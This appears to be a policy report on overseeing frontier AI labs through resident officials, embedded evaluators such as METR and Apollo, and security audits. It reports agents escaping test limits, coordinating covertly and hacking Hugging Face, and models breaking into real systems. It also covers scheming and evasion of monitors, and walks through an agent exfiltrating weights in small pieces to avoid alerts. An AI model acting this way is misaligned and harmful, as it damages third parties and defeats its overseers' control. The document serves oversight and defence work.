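Engineers try out checkpoints while training continues, so the start of internal use is less definite than the scenario suggests. A lab could let a hundred researchers use an unfinished model and call it testing. The 45-day wait would give it a strong reason to do so, since its competitors might already be using their newest models. A resident would therefore need to know from the beginning of the run, well before any formal notice, who had used which checkpoint.

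### How much the desk matters

Some advocates of supervision think people pay too much attention to whether officials work inside the lab. They argue that an overseer needs frequent information, the right to ask for more, and staff who stay with one company long enough to understand it, and that where those staff work is a practical question. A nuclear inspector has to look at pumps and valves, but a bank examiner can do most of the job on a screen, and overseeing an AI lab is more like examining a bank. The main exception is close work on a model's internals, which officials should do at the lab so that no copy of the weights leaves it.

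Lab employees do much of their work in code, logs and chat channels, so an official would probably learn more from access to those systems than from a desk at the lab. Automatic data feeds would help too, but they cover only what somebody chose to measure in advance. Being on site still helps, because a worried engineer is more likely to speak to someone she has met at lunch than to a stranger who emails her. Moving bank examiners further away also seems to have made banks take more risk. A sensible team might spend three days a week at the lab and the rest at its own office.

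### A week in the post

Suppose a government puts ten officials in a lab with 5,000 employees. One leads the team and deals with the lab's executives. Three follow training runs and internal deployment, two follow security, two check test results and incidents, and two examine how the lab makes decisions.

On Monday morning the resident official opens the log of jobs on the lab's chips and compares it with the plan she saw the week before. One large run is new to her, so she asks what it is for. She reads the weekend's alerts from the software that monitors the lab's AI agents, then checks her list of reports due and finds that the security team's is missing. She then attends the lab's weekly planning meeting, where she listens and takes notes.

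The resident official sets aside Tuesday for interviews. A colleague has noticed that the lab changed the scoring code for a set of practice tasks, and a second engineer is recorded as the reviewer. She asks the reviewer, the person who wrote the change and their manager, each separately, what the review involved. The manager describes a careful procedure, but the reviewer remembers approving the change on a phone.

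That may be a single lapse, so on Wednesday two officials draw forty recent changes from the code system and trace each one. They check how long the reviewer had the file open, whether anybody asked a question, and which training runs used the new code. Others on the team compare the list of people allowed to copy the weights with the list of people still working on that project.

On Thursday she observes the meeting where executives decide whether to give a new model to the whole research staff. ARI's scenario would keep her out of product decisions, but Wills's version of the job includes observing meetings. His version is better because if the safety team asks for two more weeks and an executive refuses, the minutes may record only that everyone agreed. Later she keeps two hours free in her private office for any employee who wants to talk, and the lab's managers do not find out who came.

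On Friday the team decides which of the week's questions to pursue and which to drop. It also talks to the officials at other labs, who can tell it whether code reviews that take only forty seconds are common in the industry or unique to this company.

### What the official writes and who reads it

The team writes up each interview and test on the day it happens and notes the evidence. Once a week it sends a short report to its head office, and most questions go no further than that. If the team finds that the code reviews are a sham, the lead official sends a findings letter to the executive responsible for safety and copies the board's risk committee, so that management can't keep it from the directors. The letter describes the fault and sets a deadline for fixing it, which might be the same evening for an unsafe permission setting. Every quarter the team also writes its own account of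 how the lab uses its models, before it reads the lab's version.

The resident official's head office should be outside the agency that is waiting for the model. At Rocky Flats, the officials who knew about illegal waste were also responsible for keeping the plant in production. NRC does not have this problem, because it buys nothing from the plants it inspects. The Defense Department deals with it partly by keeping DCMA separate from the commands that buy weapons. An AI lab's resident could report to a supervision office in another department, and that office would send the buyer any finding that affected whether to accept the model.

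The official needs enough authority to make the lab keep its promises. She should be able to read any relevant record, question any employee, order the lab to preserve logs, and require it to fix a specific breach by a set date. She should not approve research, choose experiments, hire or manage staff, or write the lab's safety documents. An official who had approved a training run would share the blame if it went wrong, which would make her a less reliable critic of it.

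Stopping a model altogether is a bigger decision, so someone more senior than the resident should make it. Under the ARI blueprint, only senior officials in named offices could issue an emergency order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The resident would supply the evidence and would need a phone line that is staffed at night.

### Officials or outside evaluators

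Leicht would give most of this work to outside evaluators such as METR. They would read the lab's chat channels, sit in its cafeteria, look through logs, request meetings with executives and investigate incidents. He prefers them partly because he thinks the government lacks expertise and its officials would be intrusive.

Leicht points out that several parts of the government are competing to run AI policy. If the Commerce Department built a team of inspectors and then lost to the Treasury, it might not want to hand them over. An outside organisation could work for whichever department won. He also thinks that evaluators have a rapport with lab employees that officials would lack. If government experts joined a lab's chat channel, he predicts, "the channel would go quiet."

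Lab employees may be unwilling to take safety complaints to a resident official, at least for the first few months. But nuclear workers do take such complaints to government inspectors. An engineer at a contractor lab may also have stronger whistleblower protection if she talks to an official than to an outside evaluator.

Evaluators would have no authority of their own. Leicht accepts that they could do little except what the government asked, and that any action beyond gathering information would need a separate government decision. He imagines a White House official phoning a lab's chief executive. That might work well in an obvious crisis, but it would work badly for a small fault like the broken camera at Y-12. An evaluator who saw the equivalent at a lab would have to persuade someone in Washington that it was worth a call.

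Officials are also easier to hold to account than private evaluators, who answer to their own boards and to whoever hired them. Congress can question officials and cut their budget, an inspector general can investigate them, and a court can review their orders.

Leicht's objection to political control is harder to answer. An administration that disliked a lab's chief executive could use its resident officials to harass the company or find out what its leaders were saying about the president. Leicht would put evaluators between the government and the lab, which he calls the least intrusive way he can think of to get the access. This would make such abuse harder but not impossible, because the White House would still decide when to call and what to demand. Congress could reduce the danger by listing the official's duties in a statute, requiring orders in writing and letting the lab challenge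 them in court. Those limits would also make it harder for a friendly administration to ignore what its officials found.

Scale is a better argument for private help. ARI expects that the government can keep enough expertise but probably can't examine every developer in every area of risk as the number of developers grows. It would let licensed private verifiers share the work later, while the government kept doing some examinations and remained the only body that could impose penalties. Officials do fall behind when they have too many companies to cover. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that the Defense Department agency responsible for protecting classified information at contractors was carrying out less than 40 per cent of its required inspections. There are only a few frontier labs now, so the government does not yet have this problem with AI.

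*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares oversight in nine industries. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of models, especially those that involve looking inside the model. It also suggests that private auditors under public supervision could check a lab's governance and security more efficiently, because such audits are already fairly standard and, apart from some security work, expose little that would harm the public. These checks make up much of a resident's week, but that reasoning fits a yearly audit of documents better than a resident who reads the lab's incident reports every morning. The study also describes who does the work in other industries without measuring whose work is better.

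The two proposals could be combined. A government official could lead the team and sign the letters, while specialists from METR or a similar organisation worked on the team under a government contract. Evaluators already work inside some labs, so the government could contract with them at first and recruit its own people over the next few years. Even under Leicht's plan, it would need some experts of its own because, as he admits, evaluators would have blind spots and the government would have to oversee them.

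### Pay, clearances and leaks

The federal field office at Los Alamos costs about $255,000 a year per post. At that rate, twelve residents at each of five labs would cost roughly $15 million a year. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* gives the same figure for the entire budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and calls it too small for the testing the centre is supposed to do.

AI specialists would cost more than that. Ordinary civil-service salaries top out a little below $200,000, and senior researchers at frontier labs can earn several times as much. Wills worries that the gap will make supervisors too deferential to the companies. ARI suggests giving the work to a body that has as much freedom over hiring and pay as a national laboratory. Governments can also offer specialists the power to make decisions on the public's behalf, which the labs can't.

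Perhaps four of the team's ten members would need to have worked on large models. Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture of computer engineers, compliance specialists and experts in fields such as cybersecurity. An experienced bank examiner, for example, would be good at noticing that a report had stopped arriving, even if someone else had to explain its contents. Five labs would still need twenty people with that experience of large models, and the model testers would be recruiting from the same small group. Each newcomer would also need some months to learn the lab's own tools, or the government would repeat the NRC's mistake with its two kinds of reactor.

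If the lab does classified work, the officials need security clearances, which can take many months, so the government should start the process before it opens the posts. At least a few of the lab's security staff should have clearances too. Otherwise, a resident might learn from an intelligence agency that foreign hackers had entered the lab's network, but be forbidden to tell the engineer who could shut them out.

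A resident official would be a security risk. Labs restrict many secrets to the few employees who need them, but her account would open almost everything, which would make her password valuable to a spy. To reduce this risk, she could read sensitive files only on the lab's own machines and have no ability to copy the weights. Her reports could describe a fault without explaining the training method behind it, and she would rarely need the details of the lab's algorithms. The Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority.

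The lab would reasonably want a record of every file she opened, because without one a thief might use her account unnoticed. But its managers could also see from that record what she was investigating. The nuclear rule against announcing an inspector's arrival addresses a similar problem. The lab's systems could record her access automatically and send the log to the government's own security staff instead of its managers. The security staff would tell the lab if they saw signs of an intruder.

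## What evaluators inside AI labs have found and been allowed to publish

During 2026 several AI companies let outside evaluators see internal models, read private records and talk to staff. These evaluators are the nearest thing so far to resident officials in a lab. All the arrangements are voluntary, and no government runs them. Most last between a few days and a few months.

### A month with four companies

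In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which warned about small rogue deployments. The pilot behind it covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed whole companies rather than individual models so that it could repeat the exercise on a schedule without waiting for a release. It tested the companies' best internal models and asked for private information about how each company used AI and monitored its agents, and how quickly its models were improving.

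METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their own secrets METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version, which the companies had no right to approve. This was an improvement on earlier deals, which required METR to submit some of its evaluations for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

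Until it approved the release of its information, any company could also leave the pilot without the public finding out. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left, readers would have seen a report on four companies and had no reason to wonder about a fifth.

The companies could remove or disguise any private detail about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits this judgement was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

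METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

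METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful author might have cut the weak claims anyway. The missing comparisons between labs are a bigger loss. Bank supervisors learn a lot by comparing banks, and a government choosing between contractor labs would want to know which monitored its agents best.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". It compared the team to resident bank examiners, though examiners don't need a bank's permission to be there. The team has company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

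Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. They have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. In October Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

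METR's earlier work on Anthropic supports Solaiman's point about expertise. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May, using the report and some private material. It found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

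METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. A government reading the same report without METR's expertise might have accepted the right conclusion for bad reasons, and then trusted the same kind of survey the next time.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

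In its longest investigation at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters to governments because a lab whose models help build their successors may develop AI with dangerous abilities sooner than officials expect.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and began two months before Anthropic announced the six-person team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

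According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most of its staff got access to them. Outsiders cannot get these dates from public releases. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR relied on records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

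In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

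Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

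Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. In interviews, one researcher said that people now tried ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress.

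METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic had given a more reassuring picture, saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, and Brinsa describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the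 private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The August statement may well have been true. If the pace of improvement doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. But a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have assumed a factor of 1.3, and would not have known that the company was unsure whether the factor had reached 2. METR could point this out only because it had both versions.

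### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on increasingly capable models, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up.

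This reason is plausible, because a study of what speeds up a lab's research will contain advice on how to speed up research, and an evaluator worried about the speed of AI development should not want to give that advice to every competitor. It is also convenient, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the missing material it applies to. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

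The terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected. Still, a reader of the November assessment can tell roughly where information is missing, whereas the Frontier Risk Report does not mark every removal.

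The November assessment also had far more of its important evidence removed than the Frontier Risk Report did. Two cases don't prove that deeper access leads to more removals, but such a pattern would be unsurprising. An evaluator with deeper access relies more on company secrets, so a company that can remove secrets will remove more of the argument. Better access may therefore make evaluators' conclusions more reliable but harder for the public to check.

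### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company describes them as pilots. The evaluators can use some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The four have different jobs:

| Evaluator | What it is trying to find out | What OpenAI will open |
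|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers |
| METR | What misbehaviour OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
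| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, and how to find and fix faults | Access for its researchers to analyse the model's internal workings |

Goodfire's role is the least like an inspector's. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this role looks a lot like contract work. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

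Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, detailed the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, but pays neither Transluce nor the staff. Transluce's team can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this reveals none of OpenAI's secrets, and any government writing a contract with a lab could require the same disclosures.

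Another term, which is much harder to defend, lets Transluce publish findings only about released models, although it will also see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI, will receive the full report, but the public won't learn what Transluce found about the internal model, even if it behaves much worse than the models on sale.

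### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against the people who train and supervise them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out Apollo's plan to check whether training rewards scheming, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affected its conclusions.

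Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two days because it was slowing down a training run. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the fact, subject to redaction. If Apollo can't access those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo's readers will learn that the company declined to confirm something, but not that it concerned a monitor.

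The rule guards against unreliable accounts from employees, who misremember, repeat rumours and sometimes hold grudges. A company would reasonably object if a public report presented one engineer's guess as fact. But a journalist or a bank examiner would deal with this by asking a second person. Under Apollo's terms, separate, matching accounts from two engineers might not be enough, depending on what counts as establishing an event independently. Asking for an attestation could also reveal who had talked, since perhaps only four people knew about the monitor.

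Employees may already be nervous about talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The accusation alone does not establish that they did it, and a lab has to be able to act against real leaks. But an engineer who knows about the dismissals might well avoid an evaluator, even one the company has allowed in. A lab that wants staff to be truthful with embedded evaluators should tell them in writing that they may answer the evaluators' questions and will not be punished for it.

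### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September 2026, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the November pilot appears much more restrictive than he promised.

Two of the four evaluators have publicly criticised their access or said it differs from what Altman promised. Transluce expects to see information that outside evaluators have not usually had, but says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo considers its access too limited for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the job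 as covering "one part of one model's training". It also reports that Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, citing the range of material it is opening and the staff support and computing power it is providing. It calls the pilot a first phase, and it and Transluce have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment, with broader and deeper access, in early 2027.

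OpenAI may be right about the accord, which lets the company decide how much access to give, but that doesn't answer the complaint about Altman's promise. An OpenAI researcher who becomes curious about a second training run can usually ask a colleague about it, while an Apollo evaluator may find it is outside the agreed scope. Mowshowitz seems right that people should welcome the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, and also recognise that it does not meet the promise. The evaluators will probably learn things that no outsider knew, but if they report that they found no subversion, readers will need to check how much of the company they could search.

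### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack

One of the shortest visits produced the most striking findings so far. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test's limits and hacked Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

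The evaluators spent six days on site. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used an unauthorised message board to coordinate and pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

OpenAI also published a technical report on the hack. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the outside account. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with one important new fact and some good plans for improving its training, supervision and response to incidents. But he thought its report mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little self-reflection about its decisions or safety culture. He found the outside account far more revealing about what the agents had done and why. Mowshowitz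 often criticizes OpenAI, but the difference he describes is easy to understand, because OpenAI, unlike the outside evaluators, was writing partly about its own mistakes.

The investigators learned a lot in eighteen person-days because they had a specific event to explain and the agents had left written records. Examining a whole lab would take far more work. METR's study of research speed took much longer and ended with a wide range, partly because the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A government could keep a small team ready for incidents even if it never stationed anyone in a lab permanently.

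Evaluators can also look for weaknesses before they cause harm. According to METR's *Updates*, outside researchers who stress-tested the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

The hack also raised the question of whether governments should depend on invitations from labs. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the British AI minister on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what companies had to report after such incidents and whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient.

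### What a government could demand

With the right law or contract, a government could insist on examining a lab itself. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR. It may have had good reasons for both decisions, but under a voluntary system the company chooses who examines it and when. An official with a statutory right of access could also stop a lab from leaving an assessment halfway through or excluding a training run because it was inconvenient.

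A government could also demand the redacted evidence and keep it confidential. The House of Commons business and science committee, which had no enforceable right to that evidence, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full version of METR's November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She repeated that the missing information could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

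The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a reason for keeping material from the public does not justify keeping it from a committee that will read it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is the stronger one as it stands. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a parliamentary committee could protect such valuable information from spies, but White did not say so. An agency with secure computers and cleared staff could meet that objection more easily, and bank examiners have handled their banks' secrets on similar terms for generations.

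Officials could act on what employees told them without waiting for the company to confirm it. If an engineer told a resident official that her team had switched off a monitor, the official could demand the logs, question the manager and require the team to turn it back on that afternoon. METR, by contrast, can recommend a repair and say publicly that it is disappointed if the lab ignores the recommendation. The official could also ask every lab the same questions and compare the answers, without worrying that a lab that compared badly would not invite her back.

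None of this would make the evidence easier to interpret. METR's team and Anthropic's researchers both saw the figures that the company later redacted, and both remained unsure how to interpret them. An official with a legal right to every file would have had the same difficulty in October, and would have needed people as skilled as METR's even to conclude "about twice as fast".

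## Security audits of an AI lab

Outsiders have much more practice checking a company's security than checking how it trains a model. Auditors have tested security at banks, power companies and defence contractors for decades, and most of their methods would work at an AI lab.

### What the auditors check

Auditors would start by finding out which people and programs can read the model weights, and which can copy them elsewhere. These would probably include researchers, the engineers who run the servers, the software that answers customers' questions and the AI agents that help with research. Weights are easier to protect when 20 people and programs have access than when 400 do, so auditors would ask why each one needs it.

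The auditors then look at how the lab vets its staff. A background check at hiring won't reveal debts, grudges or threats from a foreign government that come later, so the lab should repeat its checks on people with the most access.

Auditors also check how well the lab separates its networks. Somebody who breaks into an office laptop should not be able to use it to reach the machines that hold the weights. Companies can be wrong about this kind of separation. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had three times reached the internet during tests involving an outside company's test environment, and had then broken into real organisations' systems.

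The size of a model's weights makes a leak easier to detect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying takes more than eighteen days, during which somebody might notice. Auditors check that the limit covers every route by which data can leave. The limit does little to protect training methods, because a description of them can fit in an email.

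Finally, auditors check the lab's suppliers, because any of them could give an attacker a way in. A cloud company may host the chips, a repair firm may replace the disks, and strangers write much of the free software that labs use.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a government sends auditors to check how well a lab protects its weights. They first agree with the lab on the scope, including the standard they will apply and every place where the weights are stored. If the lab forgets to mention a backup site, the audit could find no problems and still miss the easiest place to steal the weights from. The auditors therefore make their own list of storage sites from cloud bills and network maps, and compare it with the lab's.

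Next, the auditors collect policies, access lists, logs and the results of earlier tests as evidence. They generate the access lists themselves, because a spreadsheet prepared by the lab might be out of date or incomplete.

Suppose the list has 400 entries. Software can compare all of them with the staff directory in a minute, but a person has to judge whether a manager had a good reason to approve each one, so the auditors pick 60 at random. If careless managers made 20 improper approvals, the sample has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one approval was improper, the chance is 15 per cent, so the sample would probably miss a single spy.

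In interviews, the auditors ask staff to show how they do their work. For example, an engineer copies a checkpoint to a new machine while the auditors watch, and the person on duty for security alerts explains how she handled a recent alert.

The next step is a live test, for which the lab creates a dummy file as large as the weights and protects it in the same way. A red team (specialists hired to act as attackers) tries to steal the file, starting from an ordinary employee's laptop. Only a few executives know the date, because advance warning spoiled the exercises at Y-12.

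The auditors record each weakness with its cause, its severity and a deadline for the repair. When the lab reports that it has fixed a weakness, they repeat the attack or draw a new sample. They also try a slightly different route, because the lab may have blocked only the original one.

### Passing on paper and failing in practice

In most of this audit, the auditors check compliance, meaning whether the lab has documented its security controls and put them in place. The red team tests whether those controls stop a capable attacker, and a lab could do badly on this test of performance even if it does well on compliance.

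Suppose the standard requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, physical security keys for staff logins, a log of all access and an alert for large transfers. The auditors find all four in place. The red team then takes control of an AI agent that tests new checkpoints overnight. The lab wrote the approval rule for employees, so it doesn't cover the agent, which has its own login and needs no security key. The agent copies the dummy file to online storage that the lab already uses, in thousands of pieces that are each too small to set off the alert. The log records every piece, but nobody reads it until the following week. A real thief would have had the model by then, even though all four controls worked as written.

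A similar problem has arisen with payment cards. Companies that handle card payments use scanning tools to show that they meet the industry's security standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites tests in which some of these tools missed known weaknesses. As a result, some companies received certificates despite serious security holes.

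Performance tests have limits too. A red team may have two weeks, and it can't blackmail an engineer or threaten his family. A foreign intelligence service can do both and wait for years. A red team can therefore expose weaknesses, but a failed attack doesn't show that the lab could keep out such a service. Compliance checks also cover things that a red team may never test, such as whether the lab vets its cleaners, so a government would want both kinds of audit.

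### Clearances and foreign owners

American defence contractors already work under several security regimes. A company that handles classified information needs a facility clearance under the National Industrial Security Program. It must appoint a security officer, obtain personal clearances for its senior managers, and report on its security to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The government can withdraw the company's clearance, and people who deliberately mishandle classified information can go to prison.

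The company must also disclose foreign owners, lenders and directors. For a small foreign stake, a board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified work may be enough. If foreigners control the company, the government may require that American citizens with clearances vote the foreign owner's shares. These rules would matter to AI labs, some of which have taken money from Gulf states' investment funds.

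However, a facility clearance protects only the government's secrets, and a lab's main model is usually unclassified and owned by the lab. A lab could protect its classified projects well and still leave its best model poorly secured, unless the government classified the model's weights or required their protection by contract.

### Cybersecurity certification for defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers sensitive government information that isn't classified. Most contractors that hold such information must meet 110 requirements. A contractor that scores itself starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it misses.

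CMMC is in its first phase, in which the Defense Department can require contractors to assess themselves. The second phase would have forced many of them to hire independent assessors from 10 November 2026 (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). In July the department suspended that phase but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). In late October its task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

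The department wants to reduce costs for small contractors, and independent assessors are scarce. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said there were only around 100 and the programme needed thousands. Neither problem justifies letting AI labs assess themselves, because there are only a few frontier labs and they can afford an assessor.

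Self-assessment also seems to produce unreliable scores. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors' scores had reached a record high, but that the contractors doubted them.

CMMC has the same gap as a facility clearance. CMMC applies to the systems that hold the government's information, and a contractor can keep that information on a small separate network. A lab could earn a perfect score for that network while storing its model weights on another.

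### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the attacker it should stop:

| Level | Attacker that the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
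| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's security levels are a performance standard, although RAND also suggested security measures for each level. They let a government set a goal that the public can understand, such as keeping out criminal gangs by next summer. Auditors could test a claim to have reached level 3 fairly directly. Level 5, the top level, is hard to audit because no red team can reproduce everything that a leading intelligence service would do, so auditors would have to rely mostly on their judgement of the design.

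### What RAND learned from other industries

In a 2025 study, Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records and defence contractors, and interviewed 17 people. They concluded that a regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a way to enforce the rules. The regimes worked less well when one of these was weak.

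The clearest finding from past security audits is that self-assessment can miss basic failings. The health department relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of its rules on patient records, but when officials began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. In 2019, auditors found that defence contractors that had vouched for their own security were not consistently following the rules. Some had not set up multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password.

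Mitch and colleagues also found that detailed rules are easy to check but can encourage companies to comply superficially. Rules that set only a goal give companies more freedom, but the overseer then needs enough expertise to judge each company's plan.

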